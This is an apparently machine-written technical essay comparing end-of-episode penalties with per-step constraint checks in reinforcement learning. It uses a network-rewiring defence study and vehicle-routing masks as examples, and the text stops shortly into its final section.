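# End-of-Episode Penalties as a Substitute for Per-Step Constraint Checks in Reinforcement Learning

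## Background: episodes, rewards and constraints

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. After each decision the agent receives a number, called the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Engineers use the method to control robots, cool data centres, play games and fine-tune language models.

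Many such tasks come with a requirement unrelated to scoring well. For example, a robot arm must stay within its torque limits, or a computer network must stay connected. The designer can check the requirement after every decision, or check it once at the end of the episode and subtract a large penalty from the reward if it is violated. Doorman and colleagues used the second method in a 2022 study of an agent that rewires computer networks.

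### A four-machine network

A graph is a set of points (nodes) and a set of links between pairs of them (edges). Two nodes are in the same connected component if a path of edges connects them, and a graph is connected if it has exactly one component. A bridge is an edge whose removal disconnects the graph. An edge of a connected graph is a bridge exactly when it is not part of a closed loop.

In a network of four computers, A, B, C and D, the links A–B, B–C and C–A form a triangle, and C–D, the only bridge, connects D to C. Deleting A–B leaves the network connected, but each of the three remaining links is then a bridge, so whether a deletion is safe depends on what the agent has already deleted.

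Now suppose an agent has two moves to make this network cheaper to rent. With each move it may delete a link, add a missing one, or do nothing. The triangle links cost 2 units each, C–D costs 5, and a new link from D to A or B would cost 1.

The standard terms fit this example as follows. The *state* $s_t$ is everything about the situation that bears on what can happen next: here, the links in place and the number of moves left. An *action* $a_t$ is one move. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of choosing each action. The *reward* $r_t$ is the rent that the move saves, so deleting C–D earns +5 and adding A–D earns −1. An *episode* is one complete run of the task, from the starting state $s_0$ to the state $s_T$ in which it ends, with $T = 2$ here. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some step onwards:

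$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T-1} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i$$

With two moves, the return of a whole episode is $G_0 = r_0 + \gamma r_1$.

The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), with $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. Penalties shrink in the same way. If every episode has the same known length, the designer can set $\gamma = 1$ and count all rewards in full.

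Four of the possible episodes will be useful below.

| First move | Second move | Return, γ = 1 | Return, γ = 0.9 | Components after move 1 | Components after move 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add A–D | Delete C–D | 4 | 3.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Delete C–D | Add A–D | 4 | 4.1 | 2 | 1 |
| Delete A–B | Delete C–D | 7 | 6.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Delete C–D | Delete A–B | 7 | 6.8 | 2 | 2 |

An agent trained only on rent will end up disconnecting D, since 7 is the highest available return. Replacing C–D with A–D gives the same final network whichever step comes first. But with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, removing C–D first earns a higher return because the large saving comes sooner, even though this leaves D disconnected for one move.

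### How a learner uses reward

Learning algorithms differ in how they carry a reward back to the decisions that led to it, a problem known as credit assignment. Q-learning, the best-known value-based method, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing the best-looking actions from then on. After each move, which yields reward $r$ and leads to a new state $s'$, it corrects the estimate:

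$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. No state follows the end of an episode, so the term with the maximum drops out and the target is just the last reward. A penalty at the last step therefore changes the estimate for the last action first. It affects the estimates for earlier actions only through later updates, because each estimate depends on the one after it.

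A policy-gradient learner adjusts the policy directly. The simplest version, REINFORCE, plays a whole episode and then, for every action in it, shifts the policy's parameters $\theta$ by $\eta\,\gamma^t G_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. This makes an action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it, or less likely if that return was negative. A large final penalty thus counts against every action in the episode, including the harmless ones, and only the average over many episodes separates harmful actions from harmless ones. Murphy warns that such gradient estimates can vary greatly from one episode to the next. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, typically an estimate of the return the agent normally gets from that state.

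### Adding a constraint

States, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor together make up a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A *constrained* Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds one or more cost functions $c_i$, each with a limit $d_i$. The formalism goes back to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write the problem as

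$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d_i \;\text{ for each } i$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the episodes that policy $\pi$ produces.

Because the limit applies to the average cost, a policy can satisfy it and still disconnect the network in some episodes. Suppose the four-machine agent incurs a cost of 1 for every move that leaves the network in pieces, the limit is 0.1, and there is no discounting. The best policy then chooses at random between two plans. With probability 0.9 it adds A–D and deletes C–D, for a return of 4 and no cost. With probability 0.1 it deletes A–B and then C–D, for a return of 7 and a cost of 1. The average return is 4.3 and the average cost is exactly 0.1, so the policy is within the limit even though a tenth of its episodes end with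 D cut off.

Both features of this solution can arise beyond the toy example. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the optimal policy of a CMDP may have to randomise, and *Safe Score Matching* (2026) objects to the formulation because single runs can break a condition that holds on average.

A cost limit is one of several ways to state a requirement. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) collect seven formulations from the literature and work out how they relate. Four kinds of constraint are enough to judge a final check. We write $F$ for the set of acceptable states, here the connected networks.

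| Constraint on | In symbols | For the four-machine network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the final state | $s_T \in F$ | The network is whole when the agent stops |
| every step | $s_t \in F$ for all $t = 0, \dots, T$ | The network is never in pieces |
| cumulative cost | $\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\sum_t \gamma_c^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\big] \le d$ | The average number of moves that leave it in pieces is small |
| probability of violation | $\mathbb{P}_\pi\big[s_t \notin F \text{ for some } t\big] \le \delta$ | Few episodes contain any break at all |

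The cumulative-cost constraint is the one used in the CMDP, with a separate discount factor $\gamma_c$ for the cost. Wachi and colleagues say it is popular because a discounted sum of costs has the same form as a return, so existing methods for estimating and improving returns apply to it almost unchanged.

The limit on the probability of violation comes from control theory, where it is called a joint chance constraint. It is hard to solve directly, so the usual workaround is to cap the expected number of violations. The probability of at least one violation can never exceed that number, so the cap limits the probability too. The cap is conservative because it can reject policies that meet the original limit. For example, if a policy breaks the network in 8% of episodes and each break lasts two moves, its expected count is 0.16, which fails a limit of 0.1 even though its probability of violation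 is only 0.08.

The final-state constraint is a special case of the last of the seven formulations, though the survey does not list it separately. That formulation requires $\mathbb{P}_\pi[c(s_t,a_t) \le \xi_t] = 1$ at every step, with a threshold $\xi_t$ that may change over time. Costs in the survey lie between 0 and 1, so if the threshold stays at 1 until the last step and then falls to 0, only the final state is constrained.

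Any episode that passes the every-step constraint therefore also passes the final-state one. The reverse is not true, because deleting C–D and then adding A–D passes the final-state constraint but leaves D disconnected between the two steps. In this example, both orders return 4 when $\gamma = 1$, so the stricter requirement does not lower the return. When $\gamma = 0.9$, it lowers the return by 0.6.

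Each requirement can also be relaxed to allow violations with probability at most $\delta$. For the final state, the relaxed requirement is $\mathbb{P}_\pi[s_T \notin F] \le \delta$. Experimenters estimate the left-hand side with the *violation rate*, which for a final-state constraint is the share of episodes that end outside $F$. They need to report it separately from reward because a good average return can hide it, as the 4.3 above does.

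### What "hard" means

A *hard* constraint is a requirement that is meant to hold however much task reward a violation would bring. *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses the word in roughly this sense, treating violations as unacceptable and aiming for zero cost with high reliability. Other definitions also specify timing. Kushwaha and colleagues apply "hard" to limits that must hold at every time step, and *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) writes its hard constraints as $s_t \in \mathcal{S}_c$ for all $t$, where $\mathcal{S}_c$ is the set of safe states.

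It seems better to separate how strictly a constraint is enforced from when it is checked. If a network only has to be complete when it goes live, the constraint on its final state can be hard while its intermediate states are unconstrained. A designer who checks at every step but applies only a negligible penalty for each violation is still using a soft constraint.

Timing does matter when damage is permanent. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm, which exceeding its torque limit even once can permanently damage. This is an *irreversible violation*, meaning that no later action can undo it. In the four-machine network, by contrast, the agent can repair a deletion as long as it has a move left.

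Wachi and colleagues distinguish algorithms that aim to satisfy a constraint throughout training from those that aim only for a trained policy that satisfies it. A terminal penalty belongs in the second group, because the agent learns about the penalty by incurring it. That is tolerable in a simulator but may not be on live equipment.

A cumulative-cost limit becomes a hard constraint when costs are never negative and the limit is zero, because the average cost can then be zero only if violations have probability zero. In principle, a designer could therefore take any CMDP method and set $d = 0$. In practice, according to *SB-TRPO*, existing methods in that regime either still violate the constraint or achieve safety with extremely low task performance.

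### Ways to enforce a constraint

Designers have four main tools.

- A *penalty* subtracts a number from the reward when a test fails. With a *terminal penalty* of size $p$, the last reward becomes $r_{T-1} - p$ if $s_T \notin F$ and stays $r_{T-1}$ otherwise.
- An *action mask* removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. In the four-machine network, C–D would be off the menu at the start and available once A–D was in place.
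- *Early termination* ends the episode at the first violation, usually with a heavy penalty attached.
- A *separate cost with a Lagrange multiplier* trains the agent on $r - \lambda c$, where the multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the average cost is above its limit and falls while it is below.

A terminal penalty can be written as a Lagrange multiplier applied to a particular cost. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the multiplier $\lambda$ as the "price" of violating a constraint. If the cost $c$ is 1 at the last step when the final state fails its test, and 0 otherwise, then $r - \lambda c$ is exactly the reward with a terminal penalty of size $\lambda$. A Lagrangian method adjusts $\lambda$ during training in response to the violations it measures, whereas the designer of a terminal penalty usually picks a fixed value beforehand.

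## The network-rewiring study

Doorman, Darvariu and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Network Reconfiguration for Entropy Maximization using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to defend a computer network by rearranging its links. In their scenario, an intruder has broken in through one machine, has a map of the machines nearby, and wants to reach a particular target. If the defender changes enough links, the map goes out of date and the intruder has to explore again. Security engineers call this moving target defence. The network must still work for its ordinary users, so it has to be connected when the rewiring ends.

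Doorman and colleagues rewarded the agent for raising the network's entropy, a measure of unpredictability, and simulated intruders only after training. They used two measures of entropy and trained separate agents for each.

- The *Shannon entropy* of the degree distribution measures how hard it is to guess the number of links (the degree) of a randomly chosen machine. It equals $-\sum_k q(k)\log_2 q(k)$, where $q(k)$ is the share of machines with $k$ links. In the four-machine network above, one machine has one link, two have two and one has three, which gives 1.5 bits.
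- The entropy of the *maximal entropy random walk* (MERW) measures how quickly the number of possible routes grows as routes get longer. It equals $\ln \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix (the table of which machines have a direct link). For the four-machine network $\lambda$ is about 2.17 and the entropy about 0.77.

Neither measure shows whether the network is in one piece. Six machines in a ring and six machines in two separate triangles have the same number of links, the same Shannon entropy (0) and the same MERW entropy ($\ln 2$). The reward therefore has to include the connectivity requirement separately.

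### Three decisions per rewiring

A rewiring moves one end of a link from one machine, or node, to another. The agent chooses a base node, then a second node to link it to, then one of the base node's older links to remove. Each choice is a separate time step, so a budget of $b$ rewirings makes an episode of $3b$ steps. Splitting the move up keeps the number of options manageable. The largest network in the study, with 461 nodes and 790 links, allows more than 600,000 single rewirings, but each step has at most 461 options.

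Action masks prevent the agent from picking a base node that has no links or is already linked to every other machine, adding a link that already exists, or removing the link it has just added. These masks take little computation because each depends only on the base node's own links. Doorman and colleagues used a penalty only for the connectivity constraint, which depends on the whole network.

### The reward

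All reward arrives at the last step, which the study labels $T$. If $G_0$ is the network at the start, $G_T$ the network at the end and $\mathcal{F}$ the chosen entropy, the reward is

$$R_t = \begin{cases} c_{\mathcal F}\,\big(\mathcal F(G_T) - \mathcal F(G_0)\big) & \text{if } t = T \text{ and } G_T \text{ is connected} \\ \bar r & \text{if } t = T \text{ and } G_T \text{ has two or more components} \\ 0 & \text{if } t < T \end{cases}$$

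with a disconnection penalty of $\bar r = -10$. The scaling factor $c_{\mathcal F}$ is 10 for MERW and 100 for Shannon entropy. Episodes have a fixed length, so Doorman and colleagues set the discount factor to 1, and every decision in an episode has the same return.

In this study, the penalty replaces the entropy reward, so an episode that ends with a disconnected network returns exactly −10, regardless of any change in entropy. The terminal penalty defined earlier is instead subtracted from the last step's other rewards, so a large gain can offset part of it. The reward scaling still affects how large the −10 is relative to the entropy reward. On one family of test networks, the average gain corresponds to a reward of about 2 under MERW and about 54 under Shannon entropy.

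Doorman and colleagues give two reasons for checking only at the end. First, it saves computation, because the alternative they describe is to run a connectivity algorithm at every time step to see whether a removal would split the network. (*Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) contains a similar remark, that shaping the reward may be more efficient than masking when the graph or the team is large.) Second, it gives the agent more freedom to plan. An agent that is judged only on the final network can look for long sequences of rewirings that are beneficial in combination, even if the network is temporarily disconnected.

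### A rewiring on a tree

Doorman and colleagues add a link before removing one "to suppress potential disconnections". The benefit of this order is easiest to see on a tree, a connected network with no closed loops, where every link is a bridge.

Adding a link to a tree creates exactly one loop, formed by the new link and the path that already joined its two ends. The removal that follows keeps the network connected only if the removed link lies on that loop. The base node has one older link on the loop, the first link of the old path. So if the base node started with $d$ links, one of the $d$ possible removals keeps the network connected and the other $d-1$ split it. When the base node started with a single link, the removal never splits the network.

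Take four machines in a row, with links A–B, B–C and C–D, and let the agent make one rewiring for MERW entropy.

| Base node | Add | Remove | Links afterwards | Scaled entropy gain | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | B–D | B–C | A–B, B–D, C–D | 0 | 0 |
| D | D–B | D–C | A–B, B–C, B–D | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B | B–D | B–A | B–C, C–D, B–D | 2.1 | −10 |

The last rewiring cuts A off and links the other three machines in a triangle. It gives the largest entropy gain because a disconnected network's largest eigenvalue is the largest among its components, and a triangle has more routes than any connected arrangement of four machines with three links. An agent rewarded for MERW entropy alone would make that move. With the penalty, the best move is the one in the second row, which turns the line of machines into a star around B.

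Adding a link before removing one keeps the network connected throughout any safe rewiring. If the agent removed a link first, every rewiring of a tree would pass through a disconnected network. The order does not affect the final network, however. Adding B–D and removing B–A leaves the same three links in either order, with A cut off, so the final check is still needed.

Trees are also one of the four kinds of network in the study. Doorman and colleagues generated them with the Barabási–Albert model, which grows a network by attaching each new node to $M$ existing ones, favouring nodes that already have many links. With $M=1$ (BA-1), the result is a tree. The standard formula for node degrees in large trees of this kind implies that a uniformly random rewiring would split the network about one time in five. A 30-node tree has 29 links, and hence a budget of about four rewirings, so only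 around 40% of random episodes would get through without a split. This estimate is rough because degrees shift as the agent rewires, and later moves would repair some of the broken networks. It still suggests that random rewiring would often violate the connectivity requirement on these trees. The other three families are denser and have fewer bridges.

### Training and entropy gains

The learner was a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of a table of estimates. Its inputs came from a graph neural network, which described each machine by combining information from its neighbours over several rounds, then summed these descriptions to describe the whole network. Because the same weights apply to every machine, an agent trained on small networks can also run on large ones.

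Doorman and colleagues trained an agent on networks of 30 machines, with a budget of 15% of the links. For each combination of entropy measure and network family, they used 600 networks for training, 200 for validation and 100 for testing, and they repeated the training with 10 random seeds. Training ran for 120,000 steps, and the share of random actions fell from 100% to 10% over the first 40,000.

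The study compared the trained agents with two baselines. Random rewiring makes the same three decisions at random. Greedy search tries every possible single rewiring, makes the one that raises entropy most, and repeats. The table gives average entropy gains on the test networks, before scaling. BA-2 is the Barabási–Albert model with $M=2$. In Erdős–Rényi networks, each pair of machines has a link with probability 0.15. Watts–Strogatz networks start as a regular ring, and then a tenth of the links move at random.

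| Entropy | Network family | Trained agent | Greedy | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MERW | BA-2 | 0.197 | 0.225 | −0.019 |
| MERW | BA-1 (trees) | 0.167 | 0.135 | −0.045 |
| MERW | Erdős–Rényi | 0.182 | 0.209 | −0.005 |
| MERW | Watts–Strogatz | 0.233 | 0.298 | 0.035 |
| Shannon | BA-2 | 0.541 | 0.724 | 0.252 |
| Shannon | BA-1 (trees) | 0.167 | 0.242 | 0.084 |
| Shannon | Erdős–Rényi | 0.101 | 0.400 | −0.022 |
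| Shannon | Watts–Strogatz | 0.926 | 1.116 | 0.567 |

The agent beat random rewiring in all eight settings and greedy search in one, MERW on trees. Its advantage over greedy search is speed. Greedy search slows so much as networks grow that Doorman and colleagues compared the two methods' entropy gains only on 30-node networks. In a separate timing test on Barabási–Albert networks, they ran greedy search on larger networks and extrapolated its running time beyond 150 nodes. The trained agents also kept their lead over random rewiring on networks of up to 300 nodes, except on Barabási–Albert networks with Shannon entropy.

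I would be careful about reading the gap between the agent and greedy search as the price of staying connected.

 Greedy search, as they describe it, ranks rewirings by entropy alone, and they do not explain how a disconnected result entered these averages.

### The 461-node network

For a realistic test, Doorman and colleagues built a network from one day of records from Los Alamos National Laboratory's computer network. They kept only the largest connected component and left out machines such as email servers, which have many neighbours that link to nothing else. Those exclusions probably made the network easier to keep connected, since a machine with only one link is cut off when that link is removed.

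They then simulated the intruder, which starts with a map of everything within two links of its entry point. For each machine on the map that it can no longer reach by some old route, the intruder wanders at random until it finds the machine, adding 1 to a running total the first time it meets each unfamiliar link. The score is that total divided by the number of machines, so higher is better for the defender.

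Random rewiring scored 2.07. The best agent, trained on Watts–Strogatz networks with MERW entropy, scored 4.89, an improvement of 136%. An agent trained on trees with Shannon entropy came second with 4.66. Seven of the eight trained settings beat random rewiring. The eighth, trees with MERW entropy, scored only 1.29, although it was the only setting where the agent had beaten greedy search on entropy. Entropy was an imperfect proxy for the cost to the intruder on synthetic networks too. On larger Watts–Strogatz networks, the agents kept raising entropy while that cost fell rapidly.

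Doorman and colleagues note in an appendix that they left disconnected networks out of all the downstream evaluations. They had a practical reason, since an intruder looking for a machine in another component would wander forever and the cost would have no final value. These scores therefore measure how good the defence is when the constraint holds, but not how often it holds.

The omission could matter a lot here. A trained agent always takes the action it rates highest, so ten seeds can produce at most ten different rewired versions of this network per setting, and the paper does not report how many remained after the exclusion. At a 15% budget, each version takes about 118 rewirings, compared with four to ten in training. If each rewiring had a 1% chance of splitting the network, about 70% of such episodes would contain at least one split. The agents' graph neural networks also use only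 three to six rounds, so the description of a machine draws on others at most six links away, while this network is 18 links across. The agent may therefore be unable to detect a long detour that makes a link safe to remove.

### The missing violation rate

Doorman and colleagues give no violation rate for any setting, in the text or the tables. Their figures plot entropy gains, intruder costs, running times and learning curves without separating connected from disconnected outcomes. The violation rate would have been easy to measure, since the environment already tests connectivity once per episode to assign the reward.

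The study also does not compare its agent with one that checks connectivity at every removal, so it does not measure the two claimed benefits of the final check, which are less computing time and extra entropy from passing through disconnected networks. The search for good training settings varied the learning rate, the number of rounds and the size of the node descriptions, but kept the penalty fixed at −10.

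*Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (Darvariu, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024), a later work by three of the study's four authors, summarises the rewiring study without mentioning disconnections. It also cautions generally that giving rewards only at the end of an episode makes training faster in clock time but leaves the agent with sparse feedback.

The same three researchers had by then enforced another graph constraint at every step. In *Tree Search in DAG Space with Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Causal Discovery*, Darvariu, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) built cause-and-effect diagrams one arrow at a time, masking every arrow that would complete a cycle. Testing each candidate from scratch would have been too slow, so they kept a running list of forbidden arrows. After adding an arrow from X to Y, they forbade any arrow from Y or its descendants back to X or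 its ancestors. On the largest graphs they tried, this made the search more than ten times faster than it was with repeated cycle tests.

That shortcut works because the agent only adds arrows, so a forbidden arrow stays forbidden. In the rewiring task, the list would have to shrink as well as grow, since a new link can turn a bridge into a link that is safe to remove. A final check could also give the agent more freedom in the rewiring task, because it can still mend a split network while rewirings remain. A cycle in the causal diagram can't be undone, so checking at the end would accept exactly the same episodes as checking at every step.

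## What a check costs

A per-step check can test whether the constraint is broken now or whether the episode can still end without breaking it. A mask for a final-state constraint needs the second test, because a network that is disconnected now may be connected by the end. Both tests take little compute for connectivity. For some other constraints the second test is computationally infeasible, which makes the case for a single final check much stronger.

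### Testing connectivity

We can answer the first question, whether the network is connected, with breadth-first search. The search marks any node, then its neighbours, then their unmarked neighbours, and so on until it reaches no more unmarked nodes. The network is connected if every node ends up marked. With $n$ nodes and $m$ links, the search visits each node once and looks along each link from both ends, for about $n + 2m$ lookups. Its running time therefore grows in proportion to the size of the network, written $O(n+m)$.

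An agent about to delete a link needs to know which links are bridges. Testing them separately would take one search per link, but a single depth-first search, which follows each path as far as it can before backing up, finds them all. The search numbers the nodes in the order it reaches them. The links it follows to new nodes form a tree. For each node $v$ it also records $\text{low}(v)$, the smallest number reachable from $v$ by going down the tree any distance and then taking at most one link outside the tree. If the search reached $v$ from $u$, the link $u$–$v$ is a bridge exactly when

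$$\text{low}(v) > \text{number}(u)$$

because nothing at or below $v$ then has another way back up.

In the four-machine network, a search from A might number A, B, C and D as 1, 2, 3 and 4. The link C–A gives B and C a low value of 1. D's only link is to C, so its low value is its own number, 4. Only C–D meets the condition, since D's low value of 4 is greater than C's number, 3. The same search finds the articulation points, which are nodes whose removal would disconnect the rest. A node $u$ other than the starting node is an articulation point if $\text{low}(v) \ge \text{number}(u)$ for some $v$ directly below it, as C is here. The starting node is an articulation point if it has two or more branches.

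Both searches start from scratch each time. A dynamic-connectivity data structure instead keeps a spanning forest, a set of links that connects each component without loops, and repairs it after every change. Deleting a link outside the forest doesn't affect connectivity. Deleting a forest link splits a tree in two, and the algorithm looks for a replacement link between the halves. If there is none, the deleted link was a bridge.

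Algorithms that do this in polylogarithmic time (a power of $\log n$), averaged over a long run of changes, date back to the 1990s, according to Meierhans and Probst Gutenberg's *Dynamic Connectivity with Expected Polylogarithmic Worst-Case Update Time* (2025). The algorithm in *Fully Dynamic Connectivity in O(log n(log log n)^2) Amortized Expected Time* (2016) achieves the average time per change stated in its title. An average still allows an occasional very slow change. In *Dynamic Connectivity, Minimum Spanning Tree, and 2-Edge Connectivity*, Meierhans, Probst Gutenberg and Yeh (2026) give randomised algorithms with a polylogarithmic limit on the time for each change, for both connectivity and tracking bridges.

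These bounds do little to predict running times on small networks. Chen, Böhlen and Helmer (2025), in *An experimental comparison of tree-data structures for connectivity queries*, implemented ten such structures and found that the one with the best average bound was the slowest in practice. With another structure, a single deletion from a YouTube network of 3.2 million nodes took nearly three hours. They note that brute force is fast enough for small components, so searching from scratch is the sensible choice for a network of 461 machines.

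### Counting one episode

Doorman and colleagues wanted to avoid running a connectivity algorithm at every time step, but a per-step check needs only one bridge search per rewiring, because only one step in three removes a link. That search makes the same lookups as a breadth-first search, with a little more bookkeeping.

The agent's own graph neural network is a natural baseline for the computation a check takes. It represents each machine with $d$ numbers. In each round, it sums the neighbours' numbers and multiplies the result by a $d \times d$ matrix of weights, which takes about $nd^2 + 2md$ multiplications and additions for $n$ machines and $m$ links. For MERW entropy on Watts–Strogatz networks, Doorman and colleagues used six rounds and $d = 128$. The table applies those settings to a 30-node Watts–Strogatz network and to the 461-node network, and leaves out the further layers that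 score each action.

| | 30 nodes, 60 links | 461 nodes, 790 links |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewirings in an episode | 9 | 118 |
| Lookups, final check only | 150 | 2,041 |
| Lookups, one check per removal | 1,350 | 241,000 |
| Neural network operations per step | 3.0 million | 47 million |
| Neural network operations per episode | 82 million | 16.5 billion |

On the larger network, replacing the per-removal checks with one final check removes more than 99% of the connectivity work, but that work was less than 0.002% of the neural network's operations. Operation counts understate the time the checks take, because a lookup in ordinary code is much slower than a multiplication inside an optimised matrix routine. Even if a lookup were a thousand times slower, the per-removal checks would add less than 2% to the running time, or about 11% with the smallest neural network in the study (three rounds,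 $d = 64$).

The comparison would be similar on larger networks, since computation for the search and the neural network both grows in proportion to the number of nodes and links. The reward also takes more computation than the constraint. Computing MERW entropy takes on the order of $n^3$ operations, or 98 million for 461 machines, about 400 times the lookups in all 118 connectivity checks. So the end-of-episode penalty probably saved little computing time in this study, unless the alternative was a very inefficient per-step check.

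The per-step mask in *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* requires more computation. A central planner hides parts of a map from each member of a defending team, one node at a time, and the part each defender can see must stay connected. The mask therefore blocks the removal of articulation points. The planner has to search for these points in every defender's view, which the researchers say can become "burdensome" when the map or the team is particularly large. They chose the mask for their own experiments, on maps of up to 200 nodes with at most two defenders, because they expected penalties to slow learning considerably. Much of the repeated searching looks avoidable, because each removal changes only one defender's view and the planner could reuse the other defenders' masks from the previous step.

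Checks take a lot of computation when the requirement covers many hypothetical failures. Power grid operators can redirect electricity by switching lines on and off. *Power Grid Topology Control* (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026) lists staying connected after equipment fails as one of the constraints on this switching. Chen and colleagues describe the direct way to test this kind of robustness, which is to simulate deleting every possible set of lines and check connectivity each time.

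A network with 790 links has 311,655 pairs of links, so testing every double failure this way would take about 640 million lookups. Repeating the test after each of 118 rewirings would take 75 billion, more than four times as many operations as the neural network performs in the whole episode. Faster algorithms exist for this requirement. But an operator who also needs to know whether the surviving lines would overload has to calculate power flows for each failure, and testing only once, at the end of the episode, would then save a lot of time.

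### Can the episode still end well?

The second question has a simple answer in the rewiring task. Suppose the network is in $c$ pieces. Each rewiring adds one link, which can join at most two pieces, so the agent needs at least $c-1$ more rewirings to connect the network.

That number is also enough. The network started out connected and rewiring never changes the number of links, so it always has at least $n-1$ links. If a network with that many links is in several pieces, it must contain a loop. The agent can choose a base node on the loop, link it to another piece and remove one of that node's links on the loop, which joins two pieces without splitting anything. Spare rewirings are harmless, because a connected network always has a rewiring that keeps it connected, unless every pair of machines already has a link.

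A mask could therefore allow temporary splits and still guarantee a connected network at the end. It would count the pieces, $c$, and block any move after which $c-1$ exceeded the number of rewirings left. Close to that limit, it would have to restrict the choice of base node and new link as well as the removal. The agent could then plan through disconnected networks without a final check, and the mask would need only about one linear-time search per step.

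Routing with time windows is much harder. One vehicle has to visit every customer once, each before a deadline, and wait if it arrives early. Reinforcement learning solvers usually build the route one stop at a time, with a mask that removes customers the vehicle has already visited or can no longer reach in time.

*Learning to Handle Complex Constraints for Vehicle Routing Problems* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) shows how this mask fails in an example with a depot, $v_0$, and three customers. The table uses the paper's time windows and assumes every trip takes 1.5 hours. The vehicle leaves the depot at time 0 and goes to $v_1$ first.

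| Stop | Time window | Arrival if $v_2$ comes next | Arrival if $v_3$ comes next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $v_1$ | 1 to 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| $v_2$ | 2 to 4 | 3 | 4.5 (too late) |
| $v_3$ | 2 to 6 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Back at $v_0$ | 0 to 7 | 6 | – |

At $v_1$ the mask allows both remaining customers, since the vehicle could reach either of them at time 3. If the vehicle goes to $v_3$, it arrives on time and breaks no constraint, but it can no longer reach $v_2$ before time 4. The answer to the second question has changed from yes to no, but a check of only the first question still detects no violation.

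An exact mask would allow only the stops from which the vehicle can still complete a valid route. Li, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *LMask*, define this set for a partial route $\pi_{1:t}$ as

$$S(\pi_{1:t}) = \{\pi_{t+1} : [\pi_{1:t}, \pi_{t+1:T}] \in C \text{ for some } \pi_{t+2:T}\}$$

where $C$ is the set of complete routes that satisfy every constraint. Computing it is NP-hard, as Bi and colleagues point out, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. Trying every order is hopeless, since 50 customers allow about $3 \times 10^{64}$ of them. Checking a finished route, by contrast, takes one addition and one comparison per stop.

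Bi and colleagues settle for an approximation. For each possible next stop, their mask checks whether the vehicle could go there and still reach each of the other remaining customers directly from there in time. In the example, this rules out $v_3$. With $n$ customers left, the mask requires roughly $n^2$ tests per step, and each further step of lookahead multiplies the work by about $n$. Going from one step of lookahead to two raised the time to solve 10,000 problems from 15 seconds to 4.2 minutes with 50 customers. On a harder set with 100 customers, the time rose from 48 seconds to 35 minutes, with a modest gain in valid routes. Even the one-step mask doubled training time on the 50-customer problems, from 60 hours to 120.

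A final check avoids all of this computation, but the agent then has to learn from penalties which early choices lead to dead ends.

### Options in between

The simplest compromise is to check the constraint every $k$ steps and at the last step. This divides the number of checks by about $k$, but a violation can go unnoticed for up to $k-1$ steps. If the violation is irreversible, the agent wastes those steps. If the agent repairs it before the next check, the designer never learns of it, which is fine if the constraint applies only to the final state but not if it applies to every step.

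Another option is to check only after actions that could break the constraint. In the rewiring task, adding a link can never split the network, so only removals need a check. Keeping a spanning forest reduces the number of removals that need one. A spanning tree of the 461-node network uses 460 of its 790 links, so the agent could delete any one of the other 330 without a search.

Risk can also depend on when the agent acts. Bi and colleagues found that routes mostly became infeasible in the first few stops, and they suggest limiting the lookahead mask to those stops. They also tried using the mask only late in training. Training for 10,000 rounds without it and then 100 rounds with it took 61 hours, compared with 120 for using it throughout. It produced about as many valid routes, but they were somewhat longer.

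Li and colleagues' solver postpones extra computation until it gets stuck. It starts with a mask that may allow stops it should rule out. When no permitted stop remains, the solver goes back one step, removes the choice that led there and tries another. A limit on the number of backward steps keeps the computation down. At the limit, the solver allows every unvisited customer, and during training it penalises any violations that follow. This works for planning a route on a computer, but not for choosing stops while a vehicle is on the road, because the vehicle can't undo a stop it has already made.

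The last option is to predict the result of the check. Bi and colleagues trained a second output of their neural network to imitate the one-step lookahead mask, and updated it only occasionally. This made training 1.5 times faster than calculating the mask every time with 50 customers, and 5.8 times faster with 100. On the hardest problems, the mask could forbid 20 stops for every one it allowed, so the predictor's training had to give extra weight to the rarer answer. Without that weight, the predictor sometimes got every instance of the rarer answer wrong, and the solver then found no valid routes.

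A learned predictor can block a good stop or allow a fatal one. It also misses the violations that the one-step mask it imitates misses. A designer who uses such a predictor therefore still needs an exact check of the finished route.

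## Which requirement a final check states

A final check enforces only the final-state constraint, so an episode passes even if the agent broke the requirement earlier and repaired the damage just before the end.

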